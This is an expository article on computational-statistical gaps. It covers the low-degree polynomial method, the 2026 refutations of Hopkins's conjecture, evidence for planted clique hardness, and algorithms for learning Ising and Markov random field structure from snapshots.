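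Adding links to a hidden shape can narrow the gap instead of widening it, because the links also raise the total of all the measurements, which is easy to compute. The detection gap for a single clique closes once $k$ reaches about $n^{2/3}$, or 10,000 people in a million. The group in the recovery example is this size, and it still has a recovery gap. Adding more cliques also narrows the detection gap. With cliques of 1,000 among a million people, the threshold for fast algorithms falls from 1 for a single clique to 0.1 for ten, and it meets the exhaustive threshold of about 0.03 at around 32 cliques.

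The results carry over to networks of ordinary links if the hidden shape changes each link's probability only slightly. The matching value is $\mu=(p_1-p_0)/\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$, where $p_0$ is the usual link probability and $p_1$ is the probability inside the shape. For example, raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.6 gives $\mu=0.2$.

They don't carry over to sparse networks in which the hidden group is many times denser than its surroundings. Choi and colleagues note that in these networks, a fast algorithm that counts copies of a well-chosen small subgraph can detect groups that can't be detected from the total number of links.

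## Judging whether a predicted limit can be trusted

A low-degree bound is a theorem about polynomials. It predicts what all fast algorithms can do only under a further assumption, which Samuel Hopkins stated as a precise conjecture in his 2018 thesis. By 2026 researchers had refuted the conjecture with models they built for the purpose. The predicted thresholds for planted cliques and communities have not been refuted, but a general rule can no longer justify them, so an observer has to weigh the evidence for each model separately.

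### Hopkins's conjecture

Hopkins considered $n$ members and one observation for each pair of them, or for each group of some fixed size. Suppose that the low-degree advantage stays bounded up to degree $(\log n)^{1+c}$, for some constant $c>0$. Under the conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm then achieves strong detection, provided that the problem meets three conditions:

- The planted data are noisy. Fresh draws from the null model replace a small fixed share of the observations, chosen at random, before the algorithm sees them.
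- The planted model is symmetric, so renaming the members doesn't change any probabilities.
- The null model is simple, meaning that its observations are independent draws from a single distribution.

The noise condition excludes algorithms that depend on exact relations in the data. The symmetry condition excludes models that store a message in a particular order of the members. The condition on the null model excludes problems in which the observations depend on one another even without hidden structure.

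Parity equations show why the conjecture needs noise. Suppose there are 1,000 unknown bits and 2,000 equations, each giving the parity (even or odd) of the sum of three randomly chosen bits. In the null model, the 2,000 answers are coin tosses. In the planted model, they all agree with one hidden setting of the bits. At most $2^{1000}$ of the $2^{2000}$ possible lists of answers have a solution, so a list generated by coin tosses almost never has one. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to cancel unknowns, quickly determines whether a solution exists.

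Low-degree polynomials need about $n^{3/2}$ equations, or 32,000, to do this. Multiplying the answers to a set of equations is informative only if every unknown in the set cancels, and with 2,000 equations that usually requires a large set.

Gaussian elimination also has to combine many equations, which makes it sensitive to errors. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, a check that combines 500 equations is right about 50.002% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Wein reports that researchers believe the noisy problem is hard below $n^{3/2}$ equations. If so, low-degree polynomials correctly predict the limit for algorithms that tolerate noise. Lattice basis reduction, another exact method, also beats low-degree polynomials on some noiseless problems and fails when the data are noisy.

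The planted clique problem doesn't meet the noise condition either. Resampling 1% of the pairs would remove about 25 of the 4,950 links in a clique of 100. Even if the conjecture had been true, it would have applied only to this slightly thinned clique, and an exact clique could in principle be easier to find.

### How the conjecture failed

In 2021 Justin Holmgren and Alexander Wein showed that the conjecture fails without symmetry. Their example uses an error-correcting code, a set of long bit strings that differ from one another in enough places that a decoder can repair a damaged one. The planted data are a random string from the code, and the null data are coin tosses. In a suitable code, any small set of positions in a random string behaves exactly like coin tosses, so low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish the planted data from the null data. A fast decoder can, because it can repair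 a planted string with a little noise, while a string of coin tosses is almost always too far from the code to repair. The decoder has to know which position is which, however, and shuffling the positions removes that information.

Holmgren and Wein also found a loophole in the version for continuous data. That version replaces a small share of the measurements but leaves the others exact, and the digits of a single exact number can encode a whole message. They proposed adding a little Gaussian noise to every measurement instead.

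Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, then constructed a code that can still be decoded after shuffling and used it to refute a stronger form of the conjecture. This form says that if polynomials up to degree $D$ fail, then so does every algorithm with running time up to about $n^D$, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. In their planted networks, the links of about $\log n$ special vertices contain the key to the code. An algorithm can run a decoder on every choice of these vertices in time $n^{O(\log n)}$. Yet the low-degree advantage is exactly zero up to a degree close to $n$, which would suggest a nearly exponential running time.

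This left the polynomial-time version open for networks. The same idea already gave a polynomial-time algorithm for rectangular tables, where rows and columns stand for different kinds of things and can be shuffled only within their own kind.

Buhai and colleagues also constructed a pair of matrix distributions that can be distinguished by their largest eigenvalue, even with noise, but not by polynomials of degree up to about $n^{1/3}$. This doesn't contradict the rule that polynomials of degree about $\log n$ can imitate eigenvalue methods, because that rule applies only when the signal's eigenvalue exceeds all the others in absolute value by a fixed factor. The example doesn't meet Hopkins's conditions, because the entries of a null matrix are weakly dependent.

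These examples look contrived, but *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) shows the low-degree method failing on a problem that statisticians already studied, finding a low-dimensional subspace that contains a small share of otherwise scattered points. In the simplest case, the subspace is a single point, the origin. Suppose there are 920 data points in 10,000 dimensions. In the null model, each point has its own random scale, and none lies exactly at the origin. In the planted model, each point has a 1% chance of being at the origin, and the others are distributed so that low-degree polynomials can't distinguish the two models.

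About nine of the 920 points will be at the origin, and an algorithm can find them in one pass. Yet as the dimension $n$ grows, with a fraction $1/\sqrt n$ of the points at the origin, the low-degree advantage stays bounded up to a degree of order $\sqrt n/\log n$. Polynomials work well for detecting unusually large values, but a low-degree polynomial changes too gradually to pick out a tiny region with too many points. The one-pass algorithm also works if noise shifts the points slightly or replaces some of them with null data.

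This is not a counterexample to Hopkins's own statement, because the coordinates of a null point share a scale and so are not independent. But researchers often use the method with null models outside his conditions, and for them Jia and Vijayaraghavan's result is probably the more useful warning. It involves an ordinary search for points that are too close together and uses no codes.

### A network that meets every condition

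Songtao Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted the standard version. Mao, who also developed the signed-pattern algorithm for planted cliques with Kunisky, used the same null model as planted clique, in which every link is a fair coin toss. The construction of the planted network uses arithmetic modulo 2, where $1+1=0$:

1. Give each vertex a hidden string of bits, whose length is a constant times $\log n$.
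2. Expand the string of vertex $i$ into a longer vector $v_i$ of $K$ bits, where $K$ is of order $(\log n)^r$ for some fixed $r\ge3$. Each bit of $v_i$ is a polynomial of degree at most $r$ in the bits of the string. Choose the polynomials and strings so that no small set of vectors adds up to zero.
3. Toss a coin $B_{ab}$ for every pair of positions $a<b$ in these vectors, and link vertices $i$ and $j$ if the following sum is 1:
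$$\sum_{a<b}B_{ab}\,(v_{ia}v_{jb}+v_{ib}v_{ja}) \pmod 2.$$
4. Shuffle the names of the vertices, then resample a small share of the pairs.

Apart from the shuffling and the noise, the network depends on only about $K^2/2$ coin tosses, whereas a null network uses about $n^2/2$. This difference is not visible in any small part of the network. Any $t$ pairs involve at most $2t$ vertices. If $t$ is at most a constant times $(\log n)^{r-1}$, none of these vertices' vectors is a sum of others, so the $t$ links are independent fair coin tosses. The low-degree advantage is therefore exactly zero up to that degree, which is at least of order $(\log n)^2$.

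Mao's test for the hidden structure works as follows:

1. Pick a set of anchor vertices, numbering a constant times $\log n$, and $\sqrt n$ other vertices.
2. For each of the others, write its links to the anchors as a column of bits. Extend the column with the products of these bits, taken two at a time, three at a time and so on, up to a limit that also grows like $\log n$.
3. Use Gaussian elimination to check whether some set of columns adds up to zero modulo 2. If it does, report a planted network.

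For example, a network of a million people might have 60 anchors and 1,000 other vertices. With products of up to two bits, each column has 1,831 entries: a constant 1, the 60 links and 1,770 products. That is enough entries for 1,000 random columns to be linearly independent, and Mao proves that in large null networks they almost always are.

In a planted network, every link to an anchor is a polynomial of degree at most $r$ in the other vertex's hidden string, so a product of $s$ such links has degree at most $rs$. The strings are short, so there are relatively few independent polynomials of this degree, and the columns must be linearly dependent. The proof needs $n$ to be very large. In a network of a million people, the polynomials would still allow 1,000 independent columns.

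The test still works under noise because it uses few links per vertex. With 60 anchors and 1% of pairs resampled, about 55% of the columns contain no resampled link. In a large enough network, these untouched columns contain a set that adds up to zero, and no change to the other columns can remove it. The test takes time of order $n^2$, about as long as reading the network. It works only for sufficiently small noise rates, but the conjecture covered every fixed rate, so one rate at which the test works is enough to refute it.

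Mao proves that suitable polynomials and strings exist, but not that an algorithm can find them in polynomial time. A revised conjecture might therefore exclude the example by requiring that a fast program can generate the planted data without extra information. That would be a weak fix, because Mao shows that the extra information can be as short as order $(\log n)^r$ bits.

Mao also describes how AI models helped. Mao first asked GPT 5.4 whether certain codes could survive shuffling and still allow fast decoding, and it answered that they couldn't. Mao then looked for differences in the eigenvalues of shuffled codes, an idea inspired by Jia and Vijayaraghavan's work, but couldn't make the low-degree advantage zero while keeping the difference large enough. Mao next suggested to GPT 5.6 selecting strings so that no small set of vectors adds up to zero, and several rounds of discussion led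 to the final construction and the rank argument. GPT 6 later helped reduce the test's running time from a higher power of $n$ to $n^2$. Mao checked and simplified all the proofs.

### What survives

The bounds on polynomials still hold despite the refutation, as do some consequences that researchers have proved for other tests. A small advantage guarantees only that a polynomial's means under the two models are close, so the rest of its distribution could still reveal the structure. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* rules this out in several cases where the planted model is symmetric and noisy and the advantage shrinks to zero.

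The strongest result is for one yes-or-no observation per member, such as a vote. By symmetry, the only useful information is the number of yes votes. If the advantage vanishes for polynomials of degree up to order $\log n$, no test can detect the structure, however long it runs. No equally strong theorem can hold for networks, because exhaustive search can detect hidden groups smaller than $\sqrt n$ that low-degree polynomials can't.

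When the data consist of one real number per member, the theorem rules out tests based on symmetric polynomials of degree up to about $\log n/\log\log n$. For data on pairs, it shows that the signed count of any single pattern of fixed size, such as a triangle, has nearly the same distribution under both models. Eigenvalue methods correspond to patterns with about $\log n$ links, which the theorem doesn't yet cover.

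Mao's test has no obvious use against planted cliques. If a million people include a clique of 100, the chance that at least one of the test's 60 anchors belongs to it is about 0.6%. If none does, every link in the test is a fair coin toss, as in the null model. In a sparse block model with three links per person, the 60 anchors would usually have no links to the other 1,000 people in the test. The counterexamples that meet Hopkins's conditions depend on algebraic relations among all the links, and nobody has found such relations in planted cliques or block models.

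This is a reason to keep trusting the predictions for those models, but not a proof. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that a fast algorithm can still detect after noise, but leaves open how to define that structure. For now, an observer with a new model has no list of conditions to check before trusting a predicted limit. Choi and colleagues, writing after Mao's refutation, treat their low-degree bounds only as conjectural evidence.

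The method's record is still good. Wein's survey lists dozens of models in which polynomials fail where the best known algorithms do, including variants of planted clique, block models and sparse principal component analysis. But researchers have mostly applied the method to similar problems, so its record is weaker evidence that it will work on an unfamiliar one.

### Other evidence for planted clique

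Researchers have proved that several other kinds of algorithm fail to find small planted cliques. In 1992, Mark Jerrum studied Metropolis dynamics, which starts from a small clique and repeatedly proposes to add or remove a random vertex, accepting additions more readily than removals. It fails for cliques much smaller than $\sqrt n$. But Kunisky and Mao point out that it also fails for cliques of order $\sqrt n$, which eigenvector methods can find, and that a modified version succeeds there. Its failure is therefore poor evidence of where the limit for all fast algorithms lies.

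Statistical query algorithms request averages over the data and receive slightly inaccurate answers, without access to individual data points. A single network is one data point, so researchers study a two-sided version of the problem, in which each data point lists one person's links to a second group of people. Statistical query algorithms stop working on this version at about $\sqrt n$, the same threshold as in the original problem. In some other problems, though, they need far more data than the best known fast algorithms. Wein also describes a theorem that converts many statistical query bounds into low-degree bounds and back, so the two are not fully independent evidence.

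Sum-of-squares relaxations attempt something harder, which is to certify that a network has no large clique. The largest clique in a random network of a million people typically has 33 members, but the leading eigenvalue certifies only that none has more than about 2,000. Stronger relaxations, which take time $n^{O(d)}$ for a chosen strength $d$, do little better. Barak and colleagues proved that they can't exclude cliques of size

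$$n^{1/2-c\sqrt{d/\log n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. For fixed $d$ the exponent approaches 1/2 as $n$ grows, though Kunisky and Mao note that this leaves a narrow range of sizes just below $\sqrt n$. Since certifying that no clique exists can be harder than detecting one, the theorem alone doesn't show that detection is hard. Its proof does contain a low-degree bound for detection.

Constant-depth circuits, which pass the data through a fixed number of layers of simple logic gates, fail too. This is little evidence that ordinary programs would fail, because constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can't determine whether a long list of bits contains an even number of ones, which a computer can do in a single pass.

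Reductions give a different kind of support. A reduction from planted clique converts a network into data for another problem, so that null networks become null data and planted networks become planted data. A fast algorithm for the other problem would then detect cliques as well. Researchers have found such reductions to sparse principal component analysis, submatrix detection and several problems about dense groups, so the failure to find better algorithms for these problems is also evidence that planted clique is hard.

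Reductions help show which predictions have more than one source of support. For a single hidden clique among noisy measurements, Choi and colleagues' threshold matches one that other researchers derived by reduction from planted clique. For thick cycles and paths, Choi and colleagues rely on the low-degree prediction alone. Wein notes that reductions haven't yet reproduced sharp thresholds, such as the exact point at which communities become recoverable.

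### One conjecture in many forms

Researchers have stated the planted clique conjecture in many ways, and a result that assumes one version might not follow from another. Hirahara and Shimizu removed much of this worry by proving that eleven versions are equivalent, including those for finding a clique and for detecting one.

Their theorem also shows that counting all the links is the best fast test below the threshold. Its advantage over guessing, meaning the difference between its chances of reporting a clique in planted and null networks, is of order $k^2/n$. For a clique of 100 among a million people, this difference is only about 0.3 percentage points. When each person joins the clique independently, the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that no fast algorithm has an advantage larger than $k^2/n$ by a factor of $n^\gamma$, for any fixed $\gamma>0$.

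An earlier paper assumed that no fast algorithm could achieve an advantage above $1/n$. This was false, because counting links does better, so the paper's results were no longer justified. Hirahara and Shimizu show how to repair them with a weaker assumption.

Another equivalent version concerns the worst case among networks that contain a clique but are otherwise so irregular that no program much shorter than the expected length can print them. Finding large cliques in arbitrary networks is NP-hard, even approximately, and this version differs mainly in excluding networks with a short description. Hirahara and Shimizu regard the similarity as new evidence for the conjecture. It is suggestive, but the NP-hardness proofs may depend on the networks that this version excludes.

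### What the AI results of 2026 change

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which concerned the worst-case difficulty of 3-SAT, in 1999. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity, Anthropic released its own paper soon after OpenAI's, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs.

The refutation removes support from some results about dense groups in arbitrary networks. In 2017, for example, Pasin Manurangsi used the hypothesis to show that no polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate the densest group of a given size. That conclusion may still be true, but it needs a new proof. The new algorithm doesn't make every NP problem fast to solve. Translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT, for instance, adds so many variables that the improvement disappears.

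The planted clique conjecture does not depend on the hypothesis. Exhaustive search finds planted cliques in quasi-polynomial time, which is far below exponential, and the open question is whether polynomial time is enough. An algorithm that solved the hardest formulas in slightly less than exponential time would not settle that question. The planted clique bounds for restricted classes of algorithms don't assume the hypothesis either.

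Researchers trusted the exponential time hypothesis partly because nobody had refuted it in 27 years. The case that planted clique is hard also rests partly on decades of failed attempts to find a fast algorithm. Now that the hypothesis has been refuted, such failures deserve less weight as informal evidence, especially since AI systems have begun to find algorithms that people missed.

Other AI results have made worst-case hardness more certain. Fortnow's list of OpenAI's results includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate certain optimisation problems. A related proof shows that it is NP-hard to approximate Max-Cut better than a known algorithm does. Max-Cut is the problem of dividing a network into two parts with the most links between them, which resembles the search for two communities whose members link mostly to the other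 community. But the theorem applies to the hardest networks, so it doesn't change the thresholds for typical networks from the block model.

No AI result has settled the planted clique conjecture itself. A proof would also settle P versus NP, which was still open in November 2026, according to Computational Complexity. A polynomial-time algorithm for cliques of smaller order than $\sqrt n$ would refute the conjecture, but Choi and colleagues' October 2026 review of earlier work includes none, and OpenAI's faster matrix multiplication doesn't help with cliques that small.

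## Recovering influence links from snapshots of behaviour

In the planted clique and stochastic block models, the observer sees who is linked to whom. Often, though, the observer can see only how the members behave. Structure learning means working out who influences whom from many snapshots, each recording every member's state once. The snapshots are independent draws from one distribution, so their order carries no information.

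### The Ising model and Markov random fields

Physicists introduced the Ising model to describe magnets, and researchers now also use it for social networks, neurons and proteins. Each member $i$ has a state $x_i$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The probability of a snapshot is

$$P(x)=\frac1Z\exp\Bigl(\sum_{\text{linked pairs}}\theta_{ij}x_ix_j+\sum_i h_ix_i\Bigr),$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the strength of the influence between $i$ and $j$, $h_i$ is member $i$'s own leaning, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A positive $\theta_{ij}$ makes two members tend to agree, and a negative one makes them tend to differ. The influence is mutual, so the links have no direction.

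If we know everyone's state except Ann's, the probability that hers is $+1$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-2(h_A+\sum_j\theta_{Aj}x_j)\bigr)}.$$

Only Ann's neighbours appear in the sum. If she has three neighbours with influence 0.5 each and no leaning of her own, this probability is 95% when all three are at $+1$ and 73% when only two are.

In a general Markov random field, each member still depends directly only on its neighbours, but several members can act jointly, so the exponent may contain products of three or more states, such as $x_1x_2x_3$. The order of the field is the largest number of states in one product, so the Ising model has order 2.

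### Why correlation is a poor guide to influence

Suppose Ann and Dan don't influence each other directly but share ten contacts, and each of the twenty links to those contacts has strength 0.55. Ann and Dan will agree in about 99% of snapshots, while Ann will agree with each contact in only about 90%. An observer who linked the most correlated pairs first would therefore start by wrongly linking Ann and Dan.

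The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose Ann and Bob directly influence each other to agree, with strength about 0.26. Both are also linked to Carol with strength 0.55, but Ann tends to agree with her and Bob tends to disagree. The indirect influence through Carol then cancels the direct one, so Ann and Bob are uncorrelated even though they are linked.

Conditioning on other members solves both problems. Among snapshots that match in the states of Ann's ten contacts, Dan's state gives no further information about hers. Ann's neighbourhood is the smallest group such that, once their states are known, nobody else's state helps to predict hers.

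Recovering influence links with a fast algorithm requires the snapshots themselves, not just a table of correlations. In an Ising model, the members' average states and pairwise correlations determine every link in principle, but *Interaction Screening* (2016) cites proofs that recovering the links from the correlations alone is computationally intractable in general.

### Finding neighbours when influence is pairwise

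If the links form a tree, Chow and Liu's 1968 method finds them quickly from pairwise statistics. For other networks, *Reconstruction of Markov Random Fields from Samples* (Bresler, Mossel and Sly, 2007) analyses an exhaustive search that tests every possible set of neighbours for each member. In a network of $n$ members with at most $d$ neighbours each, the search needs on the order of $\log n$ snapshots but takes time of about $n^{d+2}$. With 1,000 members and $d=5$, there are about $8\times10^{15}$ candidate sets, which would take three months to test at a billion per second.

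Bresler (2014), in *Efficiently learning Ising models on arbitrary graphs*, reduced the time to about $n^2$ for any fixed $d$. To find Ann's neighbours, the algorithm builds up a list:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. For every member not on the list, estimate how much that member's state changes the probability that Ann is at $+1$, given the states of everyone on the list.
3. Add the member with the largest effect. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no effect exceeds a chosen cutoff.
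4. Remove anyone whose effect is below the cutoff once the states of all the others on the list are known.

In the first example, the algorithm may add Dan first. This does no harm. Each addition reduces the uncertainty about Ann's state by at least a fixed amount, and that uncertainty starts at no more than one bit, so the list stays short however many members there are. Once all ten contacts are on the list, Dan has no remaining effect and step 4 removes him.

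Bresler proved that if the list is missing any of Ann's neighbours, at least one of the missing neighbours has a noticeable effect. Her neighbours influence her only through the weighted sum $\sum_j\theta_{Aj}x_j$, and the probability that she is at $+1$ rises with that sum. Her state is therefore correlated with the sum, and so with at least one of its terms. In the second example, cancellation hides Bob's effect but not Carol's, and Bob's effect appears once Carol is on the list.

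The number of snapshots that Bresler's theorem requires grows only like $\log n$, but the constant factor can be enormous. With three neighbours per member and influences of strength 0.5, that number has about $10^{47}$ digits. The method may work with far fewer snapshots, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

*Learning Graphical Models Using Multiplicative Weights* (Klivans and Meka, 2017) gave a much better guarantee, using a weighted vote. To find Ann's neighbours, the algorithm creates two voters for every other member, one that always votes for that member's state and one that votes for the opposite. All voters start with equal weight. For each snapshot, the algorithm predicts Ann's state from the weighted vote, then reduces the weights of voters who were wrong relative to those who were right. The weights converge to the true influences, and those of non-neighbours shrink towards zero.

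The number of snapshots this takes is of order

$$\frac{e^{O(\Lambda)}}{\eta^4}\log n,$$

where $\Lambda$ bounds the total strength of influence on any one member, including the member's own leaning, and $\eta$ is the strength of the weakest link. Members can have many neighbours as long as $\Lambda$ stays small. Narayana Santhanam and Martin Wainwright had proved that some exponential dependence on $\Lambda$ is unavoidable, even with unlimited computation. Pairwise influence therefore leaves little room for a computational-statistical gap.

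The running time is about $n^2$ per snapshot. Going from a thousand members to a million doubles the number of snapshots needed and multiplies the total time by about two million. Improving much on $n^2$ would be difficult even if the system had only one link. Finding a single correlated pair among $n$ otherwise independent members is called the light bulb problem, and the best algorithm that Klivans and Meka cite takes time $n^{1.62}$.

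### When members act jointly

Suppose a lamp has ten switches, and flipping any one of them changes whether the lamp is on. The positions of all ten determine the lamp's state, but if people set the switches at random, knowing only nine of them doesn't help predict it. Now suppose the ten are mixed in with 990 switches that do nothing, and the lamp is occasionally in the wrong state. Finding the ten that matter is the problem of sparse parity with noise.

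In terms of $\pm1$ states, the lamp's state $y$ usually equals the product of the ten switches' states. This is a Markov random field of order 11:

$$P(x,y)\propto\exp(\gamma\,y\,x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}).$$

With $\gamma\approx1.1$, the lamp matches the product 90% of the time. All eleven variables are neighbours of one another, yet any ten of them look like independent coin tosses. Bresler's argument for pairwise influence fails here because the lamp responds to a product rather than a sum. Klivans and Meka use this construction to show that learning fields of order $k+1$ is at least as hard as solving noisy parity with $k$ relevant bits.

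Relatively few snapshots contain enough information to identify the switches. There are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 switches out of 1,000, so identifying the right set takes about 78 bits of information. If the lamp matches the product 90% of the time, each snapshot provides at most 0.53 bits, so the observer needs at least 147 snapshots. The minimum rises to about 410 if the lamp matches 75% of the time, and to about 2,700 if it matches 60% of the time.

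With 200 snapshots and a 90% match rate, the right set matches the lamp about 180 times, and another set is very unlikely to do as well. But checking every set at a billion per second would take about 8 million years. Partly correct sets don't help guide the search, because a set with nine correct switches and one wrong one matches only half the time, the same as a random set.

Better algorithms exist, but their running times still have the form $n^{ck}$. Gregory Valiant's algorithm takes about $n^{0.8k}$ steps. Chen (2024), in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise*, notes that earlier algorithms take at least $\binom{n}{k/2}$ steps at any noise rate, so $c$ is at least one half. For 10 switches out of 1,000, this minimum is only about $8\times10^{12}$ steps, which takes a little over two hours at a billion steps per second. For 20 switches, it is back to $2.6\times10^{23}$.

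Chen's own algorithm is faster when errors are rare, taking time $O(\eta n/k)^k$, where $\eta$ is now the error rate. For 10 switches out of 1,000, it is faster at error rates between roughly 1% and 10%. Without errors, Gaussian elimination solves the problem quickly.

The low-degree method also predicts that noisy parity is hard. In the null model, the lamp is one more coin toss. A product of recorded states is informative only if, in every snapshot it uses, it includes the lamp and exactly the right ten switches. With 200 snapshots and 90% accuracy, products that use $j$ snapshots contribute

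$$\binom{200}{j}\frac{0.64^{\,j}}{\binom{1000}{10}}$$

to the squared advantage. The total reaches 1 at about $j=20$, which means a polynomial of degree 220. The natural logarithm of the number of recorded states is only about 12.

Bresler, Gamarnik and Shah, in *Structure learning of antiferromagnetic Ising models*, showed that algorithms that use only approximate averages over the data need time of order $n^{d/2}$ to learn general Markov random fields with up to $d$ neighbours per member. For algorithms in general, the only evidence is that attempts to find a fast one have failed. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) lists as open the problem of finding a polynomial-time algorithm for any $k$ that grows with $n$, however slowly, or proving that none exists.

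Polynomial-time algorithms exist for fields of a fixed order $t$. Linus Hamilton, Frederic Koehler and Ankur Moitra extended Bresler's method to them in *Information Theoretic Properties of Markov Random Fields, and their Algorithmic Applications* (2017). Klivans and Meka add a voter for every product of up to $t-1$ states. The number of snapshots still grows like $\log n$, but the running time grows like $n^t$. If noisy parity requires time $n^{\Omega(k)}$, no algorithm can avoid an exponent proportional to $t$.

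Joint influence can also show up in pairwise correlations. If a member follows the majority of nine others who act at random, it agrees with each of them 64% of the time, so pairwise correlations reveal all nine. Parity also produces such correlations when the switches aren't up exactly half the time. If each of the ten is up 90% of the time, each has a correlation of about 0.08 with a lamp that always follows the parity. I therefore expect complete concealment to be rare in systems that nobody designed for it.

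The barrier also depends on the snapshots being independent, and *Bypassing the Noisy Parity Barrier* (2024) shows how observing the system over time can avoid it.

### Hidden members

So far the observer has seen every member's state. If some members are hidden, pairwise influence alone can create the same difficulty.

A restricted Boltzmann machine is an Ising model in which every link joins an observed member to a hidden one. Suppose a hidden member has leaning $g$ and is linked to observed members with strengths $w_i$. Adding up the probabilities of its two possible states leaves the term

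$$\log\bigl(e^{s}+e^{-s}\bigr),\qquad s=g+\sum_i w_ix_i,$$

in the exponent for the observed members. Because this isn't a linear function of $s$, expanding it can produce products of several states, up to the number of the hidden member's neighbours. To the observer, those neighbours appear to act jointly.

Some of the hidden structure cannot be recovered at all. *Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines via Influence Maximization* (Bresler, Koehler and Moitra, 2018) gives an example with two observed members and two hidden ones, where every link has strength 1 in absolute value. One hidden member pushes both observed members the same way, and the other pushes them in opposite directions. The observed members then behave like two independent coins, so no amount of data or computing would reveal the links. A realistic goal is to find each observed member's neighbourhood among the other observed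 members.

Even choosing between two fully specified models can be hard. In *The Complexity of Distinguishing Markov Random Fields* (2008), Bogdanov, Mossel and Vadhan proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell which of two given models produced the data, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly. This holds even when the models predict clearly different behaviour, the observer can have as many snapshots as they want, and each member has at most three neighbours.

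In one construction, the hidden members imitate the gates of a logic circuit, and the observer sees just one member, whose state is almost always the same. The data are trivial, but calculating what each model predicts amounts to solving an NP-hard problem about the circuit. This is a worst-case result, so we can infer little from it about typical systems.

Bogdanov and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that a natural process should be able to generate its own behaviour efficiently, and some of their models may be unable to do so. They prove that the problem remains hard for efficiently generated data under a stronger, cryptographic assumption. In that version, the observed members can show the output of a pseudorandom generator, which no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses.

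These constructions need at least one hidden member per gate. Bresler, Koehler and Moitra found hardness in a much simpler setting by proving that restricted Boltzmann machines can reproduce any Markov random field of order $r$, using hidden members with at most $r$ neighbours each. These machines can therefore reproduce noisy parity with a number of hidden members that doesn't grow with $n$. If noisy parity requires time $n^{\Omega(k)}$, then learning these machines requires time $n^{\Omega(m)}$, where $m$ is the largest number of neighbours of a hidden member. Under the same assumption, finding any efficiently computable formula that approximates the observed behaviour is just as hard, even if the formula ignores the links.

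Learning a tree with hidden members without further assumptions is as hard as learning parity with noise, according to *Learning to Sample from Censored Markov Random Fields* (2021). But fast algorithms can recover such trees under mild conditions that exclude degenerate cases, which is how biologists can reconstruct evolutionary trees from living species without observing the ancestors.

### Why reinforcing influence stays visible

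Influence is reinforcing, or ferromagnetic, when every link makes its two members tend to agree. In the example with two hidden members, reversing the single negative link makes all the influence reinforcing and raises the correlation between the two observed members from 0 to 0.87.

Goel (2019) proved in *Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines with Arbitrary External Fields* that two observed members with a shared hidden neighbour always have a positive covariance when influence is reinforcing. The proof compares two independent snapshots, with $D_u$ as the difference between member $u$'s states in them. The covariance between $u$ and $v$ is half the average of $D_uD_v$. The proof expands this average into a sum of products of such differences, with coefficients built from the link strengths.

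Swapping one member's states between the snapshots reverses the sign of that member's difference and leaves everything else unchanged. Any product that contains an odd power of the difference therefore averages to zero. The remaining products contain only even powers, which are never negative. If all the link strengths are positive, so are the coefficients, and no terms cancel. The shared hidden neighbour contributes at least one strictly positive term, so the sum is positive. If the links have both signs, some coefficients can be negative, and the sum can be zero.

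The result also holds if a hidden member's links are all negative, because relabelling its two states makes them positive. Each member's own leaning can favour either state.

Goel's lower bound on the covariance is $\alpha^2e^{-12\lambda}$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the weakest link and $\lambda$ bounds the total influence on any member, including its leaning. The bound doesn't shrink as the system grows, but it can be far below the actual covariance. For $\alpha=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, the bound is about 0.0000015. Two members who share one hidden neighbour through links of strength 0.5, with no leanings or other links, have a covariance of 0.21.

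A positive covariance doesn't prove that two members are neighbours. Reinforcing links produced the misleading correlation between Ann and Dan, so algorithms still have to condition on other members. The algorithm by Bresler, Koehler and Moitra computes Ann's average state in snapshots where everyone on a list is at $+1$, and repeatedly adds the member who raises this average most. When no leaning is negative, additions have diminishing returns, and a short list built this way contains every neighbour. The algorithm then removes the non-neighbours, as Bresler's does. It takes about $n^2$ time and on the order of $\log n$ snapshots if neighbourhood size and influence strength stay bounded.

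An exhaustive search needs fewer snapshots, but the exponent in its running time grows with neighbourhood size. Bresler, Koehler and Moitra left open whether this trade-off reflects a true computational-statistical gap.

Systems with both kinds of influence can also be easier to learn than the worst case. Bresler and Buhai (2020), in *Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines with Few Latent Variables*, showed that learning is faster when few hidden members are connected to any observed member's neighbourhood. If there are at most $s$ of them, they have at most $2^s$ combinations of states, and the observed members act independently once the combination is fixed. With so few combinations, the effects on small groups can't all cancel, so the algorithm only has to search groups of up to $2^s$ members. With two hidden members that each have 20 neighbours, the running time falls from about $n^{20}$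 to $n^5$.

Recovery is also faster when links are weak. In *From Boltzmann Machines to Neural Networks and Back Again*, Goel, Klivans and Koehler (2020) gave an algorithm whose running time depends mainly on the total strength of a hidden member's links rather than their number. If a hidden member has $m$ neighbours but its total influence stays bounded, they expect a running time of about $n^{\log m}$ under mild conditions, compared with $n^m$ for earlier methods.

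## Recovering influence links by watching the system change

A snapshot of the lamp and its switches shows the combined effect of all ten switches. Someone watching in the room can look at each switch separately. If the lamp tends to change just after a particular switch moves, while the others stay still, that switch matters. The observer can therefore find the ten switches one at a time instead of searching through sets of ten.

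### Glauber dynamics

The standard model of a changing system is Glauber dynamics. At each step, one randomly chosen member redraws its state, using the Markov random field's probabilities for that member given everyone else's current state. The new state may be the same as the old one. Economists use the same process to describe people who usually, but not always, choose the best response to what their contacts are doing.

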